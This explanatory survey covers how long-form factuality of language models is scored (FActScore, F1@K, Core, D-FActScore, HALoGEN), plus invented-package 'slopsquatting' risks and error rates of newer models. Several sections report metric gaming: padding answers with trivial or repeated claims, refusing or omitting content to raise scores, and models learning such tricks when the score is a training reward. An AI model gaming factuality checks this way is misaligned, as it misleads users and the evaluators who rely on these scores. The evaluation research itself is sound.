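The simplest score is factual precision, P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The Venzel biography scores 8/10 = 0.8, while an answer that only calls her a chemist scores a perfect 1.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer made up of one correct fact has the same precision as an answer made up of fifty, though it is far easier for a model to produce. They also report the detail level, which is S, to tell such answers apart. Length would be a poor substitute because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims.

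Many researchers combine accuracy and detail in a single number called F1@K, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced along with SAFE. It needs a target, K, for the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain. Recall at K measures how close the answer comes to the target, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low:

R_K = min(1, S/K)

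F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table applies the formulas to three answers about Venzel, first with a target of 10 and then with a target of 20.

| Answer | S | T | P | R_10 | F1@10 | R_20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The original biography | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
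| A longer biography, half of it wrong | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The single safe fact now ranks last, but the order of the two biographies depends on K. With a target of 20, the longer one scores higher despite its 20 unsupported claims.

F1@K can also reward guessing. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. With K = 20, adding any claim with more than a 27% chance of being right would raise the original biography's expected score. *VERISCORE*, which adopted F1@K, acknowledges that it favours longer answers and penalises short, direct ones when other models add background. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise further, and false claims only lower the score.

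Researchers also need a rule for answers that contain no claims. FActScore leaves out refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Amatya and colleagues instead gave every answer without claims a precision of zero. This rule greatly lowered the score for FAITH, one of the training methods they tested, because the trained model often replied with a single word. On general factual prompts, its precision was 0.10 under their rule and 0.78 when they left those answers out.

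Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the precision score. In their tests, Alpaca and Vicuna models of the same size had nearly the same precision. But at 13 billion parameters, Vicuna averaged 51 claims per biography and declined 23% of requests, while Alpaca averaged 17 and declined none. HALoGEN also reports separate figures for how often a model answers and how often it is wrong.

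### How many facts should an answer contain?

K is easy to set when the task specifies what an answer must include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a task in which the model must include every claim on a given list, so K is the length of the list. Open questions have no such list, so *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the compared models, separately for each kind of prompt. This gave 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

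A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the study. The median also includes unsupported claims, but recall counts only supported ones, so when models make many errors, even an answer of typical length falls short of the target.

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same answers with values of K from five different pools of models. For biographies, K ranged from 5 to 29. The lowest value came from a pool with five variants of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median, and the highest came from one model scored alone. When K rose from its lowest value to its highest, the untrained Llama model's F1@K fell from 0.442 to 0.331 on biographies and from 0.684 to 0.574 on general prompts.

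The order of the models barely changed, so the choice of K matters little when a single study compares models that write at similar length. Small gains are more sensitive to K. Raising K from 20 to 23 for biographies, along with a similar change for general prompts, made one method's improvement statistically insignificant. F1@K scores from two papers that used different pools are not comparable.

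Counting also can't show which facts are missing. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that ends when she is declared illegitimate. It leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, take the facts an answer should cover from documents instead of from other models. They retrieve texts about the question, extract the facts and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version counts important facts more. The six models they tested generally covered a larger share of the important facts than of the full set.

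Their results on LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers on many topics, show how a model can raise its recall but lower its precision by writing more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, 44.4%, but it wrote about eight claims for every reference fact and had the lowest precision, 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 42.6% with about five claims per reference fact, and its precision was ten points higher.

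This kind of recall depends on what the search finds, and the reference lists averaged only 7 to 11 facts. Precision can be very low because it is checked against the same passages. Llama 3.1's biographies scored 8%, compared with 35% when Amatya and colleagues checked the same model's biographies with web searches. It can also be hard to decide whether an answer covers a reference fact. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that several statements may imply a fact only when taken together, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. For example, if an answer gives Venzel's birth year and her age when she published her textbook, it has effectively given the publication date.

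### Trivial, repeated and empty statements

Precision and F1@K give every supported claim the same credit, however little it tells the reader. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn perfect precision by repeating ten times that he is human.

Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to check before verification. It starts from statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A small model estimates the probability of each claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so less likely claims weigh more. Core then picks the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. If a splitter produces both "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" and "Michael Collins was a pilot",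 Core keeps only the first.

Core also prevents models from getting credit by listing every possible answer. A response that claims both "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails" would otherwise score 50%. Core keeps only the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is false.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to fill biographies with trivial or repeated statements.

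| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. GPT-2 scored much lower with repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

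Jiang's team made these texts deliberately bad, so the experiment shows that padding can inflate a model's FActScore, but not how often this happens in ordinary answers. Models can also learn such tricks when the score is their training reward. Core also lowers the scores of normal answers. The drop was substantial in one case, from 83.4% to 71.3% for Mistral's answers to medical questions, so scores computed with Core are not comparable with scores computed without it.

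Some scores rise when a summary is padded with text that adds no information about the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied programs that score a summary by comparing it with its source. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. Appending this phrase, or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate, typically raised the scores from four of the six programs by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summaries' real errors did.

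The claim verifier MiniCheck was one of the four. In an example chosen for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for the statement that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the fragment followed it. Splitting the summary into claims first should limit this trick, because the fragment would then be separate from the claims whose scores it is meant to raise.

GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to rate each summary, hardly reacted to the phrases, but it sometimes relied on its memory instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts, along with one summary that matched the article and another that matched the real world. It preferred the real-world summary in 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2%. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend scores that focus on a summary's core content, but did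 not build one.

### True facts, false portrait

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how an answer combines them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a figure from American football. No such man existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

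Chiang and Lee's version of the score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. If it chose the swimmer's page for the Hanley biography, the claim about the death date would fail.

The researchers collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave each model five retrieved passages to write from. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

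| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Lives a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate life for each person, while Llama blended them into one. D-FActScore, the stricter check, moved Llama from second place to last. Llama had scored well on FActScore partly because it copied sentences from the passages well, which keeps each claim accurate but doesn't separate the facts about different people. The drops in score would be smaller for a normal set of names, since Chiang and Lee chose only ambiguous ones. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but caught fewer of the errors, giving Llama 86.4%.

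Grouping claims by person doesn't help when the false part is the connection between two facts. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts pass if the splitter drops the "because". VeriScore can keep such a connection by leaving a sentence whole, such as the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. But search results rarely contain evidence about the connection itself, so the verifier is likely to reject such long claims whether or not they are true.

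### True but irrelevant

An answer can also be accurate and varied but off topic. When Chen and colleagues asked a model they were training who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail level.

The human annotators in the FActScore study marked 8% to 15% of each model's claims as irrelevant. Perplexity AI had many such claims because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was writing about. VeriScore has no relevance label, so Amatya and colleagues had a language model judge whether each claim addressed the prompt. For each model that wrote full-length answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

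Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general prompts. It also changed some close comparisons. For example, on general prompts, the model trained with FactGRPO scored slightly higher than the untrained one before filtering (62.4% against 61.8%) and lower afterward (47.1% against 49.1%), though neither difference was statistically significant.

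However, the filter also makes mistakes, mostly by removing relevant claims. In the audit of 300 claims, two annotators also judged relevance. Where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so they were not lenient about what counted as relevant. The 55% is based on only about 65 claims.

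If the same error rate applies to all supported claims the filter removed, the real drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general prompts. Unfiltered precision counts padding toward the score, while filtered precision leaves out some facts readers would want, so the share of claims that are both supported and relevant probably lies between the two.

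## What does HALoGEN test, and how did models do?

Most of the scores so far come from biographies and general questions. Ravichander and colleagues released the HALoGEN benchmark in January 2025. It extends claim-level checking to nine tasks, including writing code, summarising news and finding scientific papers. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

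HALoGEN contains 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. The model should answer in six of the tasks and decline in the other three, because those requests are based on something false or impossible.

| Task (number of prompts) | Should the model answer? | Example prompt | Atomic unit | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages (1,085) | Yes | Write a Python program that stacks columns into rows | An imported package | Lookup in the Python Package Index, then in Python's own list of modules |
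| Summarisation (1,278) | Yes | Summarise this news article | A short statement | A language model compares it with the article |
| Simplification (1,000) | Yes | Make this passage about strokes easier to read | A short statement | A language model compares it with the passage |
| Biographies (682) | Yes | Tell me a bio of Iggy Azalea | A short statement | FActScore |
| Yes/no questions with justification (1,500) | Yes | Is 7411 a prime number? If not, factorise it | The yes or no, and each factor, senator or flight given in support | A program that knows the answer |
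| Counting questions (1,014) | Yes | How many planets start with the letter M? | The number and each item listed | A program with a fixed list |
| Scientific references (1,780) | No | Find papers showing that chloroquine cures coronavirus | A paper title | Lookup in Semantic Scholar, an index of papers |
| Historical events (1,500) | No | Describe the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt | The claim that they met | A language model judges whether the answer confirms the meeting |
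| False presuppositions (1,084) | No | List two continents that contain the letter V | Each item listed | A program with a fixed list |

Ravichander and colleagues built the historical task from 1,500 pairs of people whose lives did not overlap, such as James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche, who was born 25 years after Watt died. They drew the pairs from 400 well-known people. For the references task, they collected false claims from sources such as a biology database and a benchmark of common misconceptions. The counting questions combine 13 lists, such as planets, US states and chemical elements, with 26 letters and three conditions (an item must start with the letter, end with it or contain it).

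Only four of the nine tasks use a language model to decide whether a unit is correct. The other five use a program or a lookup, although a language model often has to extract the units from the answer first.

### Three scores

Unlike FActScore, which leaves out refusals, HALoGEN has scores for both errors and refusals:

- The response ratio is the share of prompts that the model answers.
- The hallucination score is the share of units in an answer that the verifier does not support, averaged over the answered prompts.
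- The utility score combines the two. When the model should answer, it earns the supported share of its units, or zero if it declines. When it should decline, it earns 1 for declining and 0 for answering.

Suppose a model gets two prompts from a task, answers one and declines the other. The table shows its scores in two cases. In the first, the task is biographies and the answer is the Venzel biography. In the second, the task is scientific references and the answer lists four papers, one of them invented.

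| Task | Unsupported units in the answer | Response ratio | Hallucination score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4 |
| Scientific references | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

The model gets no credit for the three real papers, because it should not have offered any support for a false claim. In the biography task, a model that admits it does not know an obscure person gets the same utility score as one that writes a biography in which every claim is false. Kalai and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for creating the same incentive to guess, but here readers can at least see the hallucination score and the response ratio separately.

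### Results for 14 models

Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models from eight families and collected about 150,000 answers. The models ranged from Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The table gives results for three of the stronger models and the range across all 14. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Task | Measure (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | All 14 models |
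|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Hallucination score | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0–7 |
| Summarisation | Hallucination score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2–70 |
| Simplification | Hallucination score | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5–47 |
| Biographies | Hallucination score | 13 | 17 | 35 | 13–69 |
| Yes/no questions | Hallucination score | 86 | 83 | 87 | 39–89 |
| Counting questions | Hallucination score | 63 | 66 | 69 | 63–94 |
| Scientific references | Prompts answered | 48 | 67 | 73 | 3–95 |
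| Historical events | Prompts answered | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0–87 |
| False presuppositions | Prompts answered | 39 | 38 | 55 | 33–99 |

The paper's summary gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 4% to 86%, though its results table lists 3% for summarisation. GPT-4 answered 29% of the prompts it should have declined, the lowest share of any model. The 29% is an average of three very different results. GPT-4 almost never described an impossible meeting, but it supplied references for nearly half of the false claims, and a third of those references did not exist.

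Models that did well on one task did not always do well on others. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied for the highest average utility on the tasks that call for an answer, but GPT-4 came eleventh of 14 on the yes/no questions. RedPajama 3B came first on the yes/no questions and twelfth on biographies. Mistral 7B was the best at declining requests for impossible lists but treated 68% of the impossible meetings as real. Rankings agreed closely only for similar tasks, such as summarisation and simplification.

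Larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same Llama family on four of the six tasks that call for an answer. They were not consistently better at declining to answer when they should. Llama 2 13B answered 95% of the impossible list requests, while the 7B version answered 50%.

Alpaca 7B had some of the highest utility scores, but they are weak evidence of its honesty because a model can score well by leaving out packages and references. It tied for the highest utility on code, 0.96, but imported only 29 packages in response to 1,085 prompts. A program that imports nothing contains no invented packages, so it counts as error-free whether or not it works. Alpaca also had the highest utility on scientific references, 0.97, because an answer without any references counts as declined.

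The same rule lowers the code scores of better models. GPT-4 imported 1,348 packages, and the verifier marked 82 of them (6%) as invented. The published 4% is an average over programs, including those with no imports.

### Why GPT-4 scored 86% on yes/no questions

The yes/no task consists of three sets of 500 questions, and every question within a set has the same correct answer. The first set asks whether a number is prime, and the answer is always "yes". The second asks whether a US senator from a given state ever attended a given college. The third lists 12 one-way flights and asks whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The answer to every question in the second and third sets is "no".

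Fixed answers make the justifications easy to check, since any factor given for a prime number is wrong, and so is any senator named. But they also mean that when a model wrongly says a number is not prime, every factor it lists in support is false, and the whole answer gets a hallucination score of 100%. GPT-4's 86% is therefore close to the share of questions it got wrong, and does not measure how much of its writing in ordinary use was false.

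A model that always answered "no" would get a third of these questions wrong, and one that guessed at random would get half wrong. GPT-4 did worse than either, so it seems to have leaned towards the wrong answer in each set. RedPajama's best score of 39% is about what a weak model would get by mostly answering "no". If half of the numbers had been composite and half of the trips possible, a model that leaned towards one answer would have been right about as often as wrong, and the scores would have better reflected what the models could work out.

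The prompts also require the model to answer yes or no before writing anything else. Few people could tell at a glance whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000, the range used here, is prime. Models that reason before they answer should do much better, but none of the 14 models tested did this.

The counting questions have a similar drawback because they depend on spelling more than on knowledge of the world. Without these two tasks, GPT-4's average hallucination score on the tasks that call for an answer would fall from 29% to 6%.

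### How far to trust the scores

Ravichander and colleagues checked three of the language-model verifiers by hand, using 100 units for each, and agreed with 91% of the verdicts for summarisation, 92% for simplification and 83% for historical events. With this much disagreement, a gap of one or two points between the best summarisers is weak evidence that one is better than another. GPT-3.5 may also have judged its own summaries, because the paper's main text names it as the judge, although an appendix gives a Llama 3.1 model as an example.

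HALoGEN does not report a similar test for the language models that extract lists, titles and factors from answers. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of several stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately,", so a full biography that said "Unfortunately, she died young" could count as a refusal.

HALoGEN checks each task against a single source, so it would count a genuine paper as invented if Semantic Scholar did not list it. It also accepts a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim it is cited to support. Ravichander and colleagues left this second error to later work.

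None of the three scores measures coverage, or whether an answer contains everything it should. GPT-4's biographies averaged 37 claims and Llama 2 13B's averaged 12, but GPT-4 got no credit for the extra detail. The paper reports the average number of units per answer but sets no target, because the right number depends on the task. A summary, for instance, should contain less than the original article.

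### Invented package names as a security risk

An invented package name can do more damage than an invented birth date. Programmers install packages with a single command that downloads code from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can claim an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the package names it invents and upload malicious packages under those names. If the model later suggests one of these packages and a programmer installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

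Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this opportunity arises. In April 2026 he gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. That November he checked the package names against the live registries. The models had invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name.

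Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages when counted per package but the lowest when counted per answer. It declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Without the refusal rate, a reader could take GPT-5.4-mini for either the best or the worst model.

In 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues found average hallucination rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov reused their questions, and DeepSeek's model, the only open one in the new study, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models have caught up. Commercial models have improved much less, and part of their apparent gain may come from a change in how hallucinations were counted.

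That change concerns Python packages whose registry name differs from the name used to import them. Churilov's earlier versions counted such imports as invented. Correcting this mistake and some smaller ones lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. With the old method, the 2026 models' rates would have been 4.6% to 6.1%, a range that includes the 2024 commercial average.

HALoGEN's package check has the same weakness. Its examples of invented packages include "rest_framework", which is the correct import name for a real package that PyPI lists as "djangorestframework". Its hallucination scores for code are therefore probably too high for most models.

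Models from different companies sometimes invent the same package names. Churilov found 104 that all five models produced, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several products. Attackers do not seem to be doing this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to reserve them. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

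Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. With groups this small, only a large effect of publication would have been detectable.

The rate also depends heavily on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small coding models that run on a user's own computer. Invented packages appeared in 0–10% of runs on routine tasks and in 40–73% of runs on prompts written to elicit them. Half of the packages their detector flagged already existed on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a plain lookup like HALoGEN's would have accepted them.

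Larger models also treat nonexistent things as real when a request mentions them. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models did this when one request mentioned a nonexistent npm package. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft. This false attribution makes the answer more dangerous, because a programmer who trusts Microsoft has less reason to look the package up.

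These requests resemble HALoGEN's prompts with false presuppositions, and the problem extends beyond code. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, reports that questions with false premises caused errors in every tested model.

### Error rates of newer models

HALoGEN's published results include no models newer than 2024. As of October 2025, the project page by Ravichander and colleagues still described only the original 14 models. Results for newer models would be hard to interpret because the prompts are public and those models may have been trained on them. Bang and colleagues try to limit this problem in HalluLens by generating new test questions instead of using a fixed set.

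The closest equivalents to HALoGEN's results for newer models are claim-level error rates from their developers and from other benchmarks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search turned on. Errors appeared in 4.5% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. Gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 averaged 7.7, so most of the improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

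A language model with web access graded the claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with 75% of its verdicts on whether claims were factual. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, the grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of claims, so the 4.5% is better evidence of an improvement over o3 than of the true error rate.

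OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025. Overall, it did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With web search, its error rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events.

More recent figures from OpenAI are harder to use. According to *Public evidence library*, a website that collects companies' claims, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. This relative drop doesn't show how many claims were still wrong.

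When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. The card's own test uses conversations that users had flagged and counts whole answers rather than claims. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in normal use. Nobody can compare the 4.2% with GPT-5's 4.5% without knowing whether the 4.2% refers to claims or answers.

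Independent tests on harder questions give far higher hallucination rates. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with a language model playing a user who asks two follow-up questions. The researchers told the tested models to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. For programming, they instead counted answers with at least one invented package, import or function call.

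| Model | Legal claims (%) | Research claims (%) | Medical claims (%) | Programming answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

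GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search has an error rate below 1% on legal prompts in OpenAI's test and 35.6% in HalluHard. Both figures can be right because the tests measure different things. OpenAI looked for factual errors in answers to everyday prompts. Fan and colleagues chose specialised questions, and they count a true claim as an error if the model cites the wrong source for it.

Most failures involved real sources that did not support the claim. On research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still went beyond what the cited paper contained, partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found and often had to describe papers without reading them in full.

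The judge in HalluHard reads full texts, including PDFs, instead of search excerpts. On about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, it agreed with two annotators' joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% on whether it supported the claim. SAFE's agreement rates were 94% and 82%. The sample is small and covers one subject, but a judge that is wrong on about an eighth of claims could not by itself produce error rates of 50% or more.

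Easier tests no longer separate the best models well. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, even without web search.

They also wrote short questions about made-up artworks and papers, much like HALoGEN's requests for things that do not exist. The models declined these more often than questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, which they tended to answer with guesses. This is consistent with the results on bait packages, because a question about a made-up painting leaves open whether the painting exists, whereas a request for help with a made-up package assumes that the package does.

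## How does HALoGEN trace wrong claims to training data?

Error rates show how often models are wrong but not why. To look for causes, Ravichander and colleagues took some of the wrong claims that HALoGEN had exposed and searched large collections of training text for the facts involved. They sort errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the pretraining data, but the model still got it wrong.
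- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the pretraining data, or a fact that was right in its original setting but loses its meaning outside it.
- Type C: neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was in the pretraining data, and the model over-generalised from other things it had learned.

Suppose a model gives Klara Venzel's birth year as 1911, but she was born in 1914. The error is Type A if the pretraining data included an article with the right year. It is Type B if the data included a website that wrongly gave 1911, or a page about another Klara Venzel who was born in 1911. It is Type C if the data contained no birth year for her.

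An error can be both Type A and Type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, since a training set could include both accurate news articles about his birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. The type therefore depends on the answers to two questions:

| | An incorrect fact was in the data | No incorrect fact was in the data |
|---|---|---|
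| **The correct fact was in the data** | Types A and B | Type A |
| **The correct fact was not in the data** | Type B | Type C |

Different types of error may need different remedies. Ravichander and colleagues speculate that letting a model look things up could help with rare facts if the database contains them. If it doesn't, a model that expresses uncertainty might do better. Removing false statements from the training data would help with only some Type B errors and none of the other types.

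To answer the two questions, researchers need the training data, which most developers keep secret. Of the models in these case studies, only OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a public training dataset, Dolma. For Meta's Llama models, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web pages that Meta had used in training the first Llama. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of the training data for the much older GPT-2.

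### Invented packages

For code, the researchers checked whether each invented package name appeared in the corpus, and treated a match as a Type B error.

| Model | Corpus | Different names invented | Found | Not found | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 73 | 28 | 45 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 53 | 23 | 30 | 43 |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 58 | 26 | 32 | 45 |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 61 | 31 | 30 | 51 |
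| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 29 | 21 | 8 | 72 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 | 22 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 | 12 | 52 |

Llama 3 70B has the highest share of names found in C4. It produced about as many of these names as Llama 2 7B did (21 against 23), but its share is higher because it produced far fewer names that were not in C4 (8 against 30). Its share is based on only 29 names, so the true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 85%.

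The table counts each name once, however often a model used it. GPT-4's 82 invented imports used only 25 names, so a few names could account for most of its errors. The share of errors with a match in the corpus may therefore be quite different from the share of names that have one.

To find out why these names appear in training text, Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five names per model. They found five reasons:

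- The name refers to a file in the programmer's own project.
- The package index lists the package under a different name.
- The package is deprecated, meaning that its developers no longer recommend it.
- The name belongs to a class or function inside another package.
- The program is not written in Python.

In most of these cases the training text was correct. For example, a programmer's code may import a file called "my_class" from the same folder and work. The import fails only when a model copies it into a program without that file, so the error is a fact taken out of context.

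The second reason is the same fault in the package check that affected "rest_framework". The check counted "win32com" as wrong for GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, although it is the correct import name for a module that programmers install as "pywin32". It also counted "geometry_msgs" as wrong for GPT-4, although that package is part of a robotics toolkit distributed outside the Python Package Index. Ravichander and colleagues did not count how many names fell under each reason, so the number of real errors among the matches is unknown.

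The OLMo result is the best evidence that models also make names up. OLMo's developers published the data from its initial training, and 45 of its 73 invented names do not appear in that data. A few of those 45 may have come from OLMo's later training as an assistant, which used other data.

### Impossible meetings and senators' colleges

A package name is a single string, so it is easy to search for in the training data. For claims about people, the researchers had to decide what counted as finding a fact, and set different rules for each task.

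| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings between people who never overlapped | For both people, the name appears in a document with the dates of birth and death | Both names appear in the same document | For at least one of them, no document contains the name and the dates |
| Senators' education | The corpus includes a Wikipedia article with the correct college | The senator's name appears with the wrong college, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim | The name does not appear in any document with either college |

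Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented accounts of meetings from each of OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The names of the two people in an account rarely appeared in the same document, so few of the errors were Type B. The rule counts any document containing both names as a Type B source, even if it says nothing about a meeting, such as a list of famous Europeans that includes James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche. Since even documents like these were rare, the models are very unlikely to have been repeating stories they had read.

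Type A has an unusual meaning in this task because probably no document states that Watt and Nietzsche never met. A model has to infer this from Watt's death in 1819 and Nietzsche's birth in 1844. It may be able to recall both dates and still treat the meeting as real when a prompt calls it famous. Better recall would not fix such an error, because the model failed to use the facts.

The correct answer in the senator task is always no, so every senator a model names comes with a false claim about the senator's education. Asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, for example, Mixtral answered yes and named John Breckinridge. Ravichander and colleagues took the correct colleges from Wikidata, a public database, and examined 500 instances for OLMo and five Llama models. For the Llama models, C4 often contained the correct college, which makes those errors Type A.

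The rule that models must start with yes or no also complicates this result, because a model that answered "yes" then had to name somebody. It could have learned correctly where Breckinridge studied and still name him because it had already answered "yes".

### Errors about a text the model was given

The three types do not fit summaries and simplifications, where the prompt gives the model the relevant facts. Ravichander and colleagues therefore treat unsupported inferences from the given text as a fourth source of error. To study the better summarisers, they excluded the four of 14 models with a utility score below 0.85 on the task, then read 100 statements from the rest that the verifier had marked as unsupported. They discarded ambiguous cases and those where the splitter had made a mistake.

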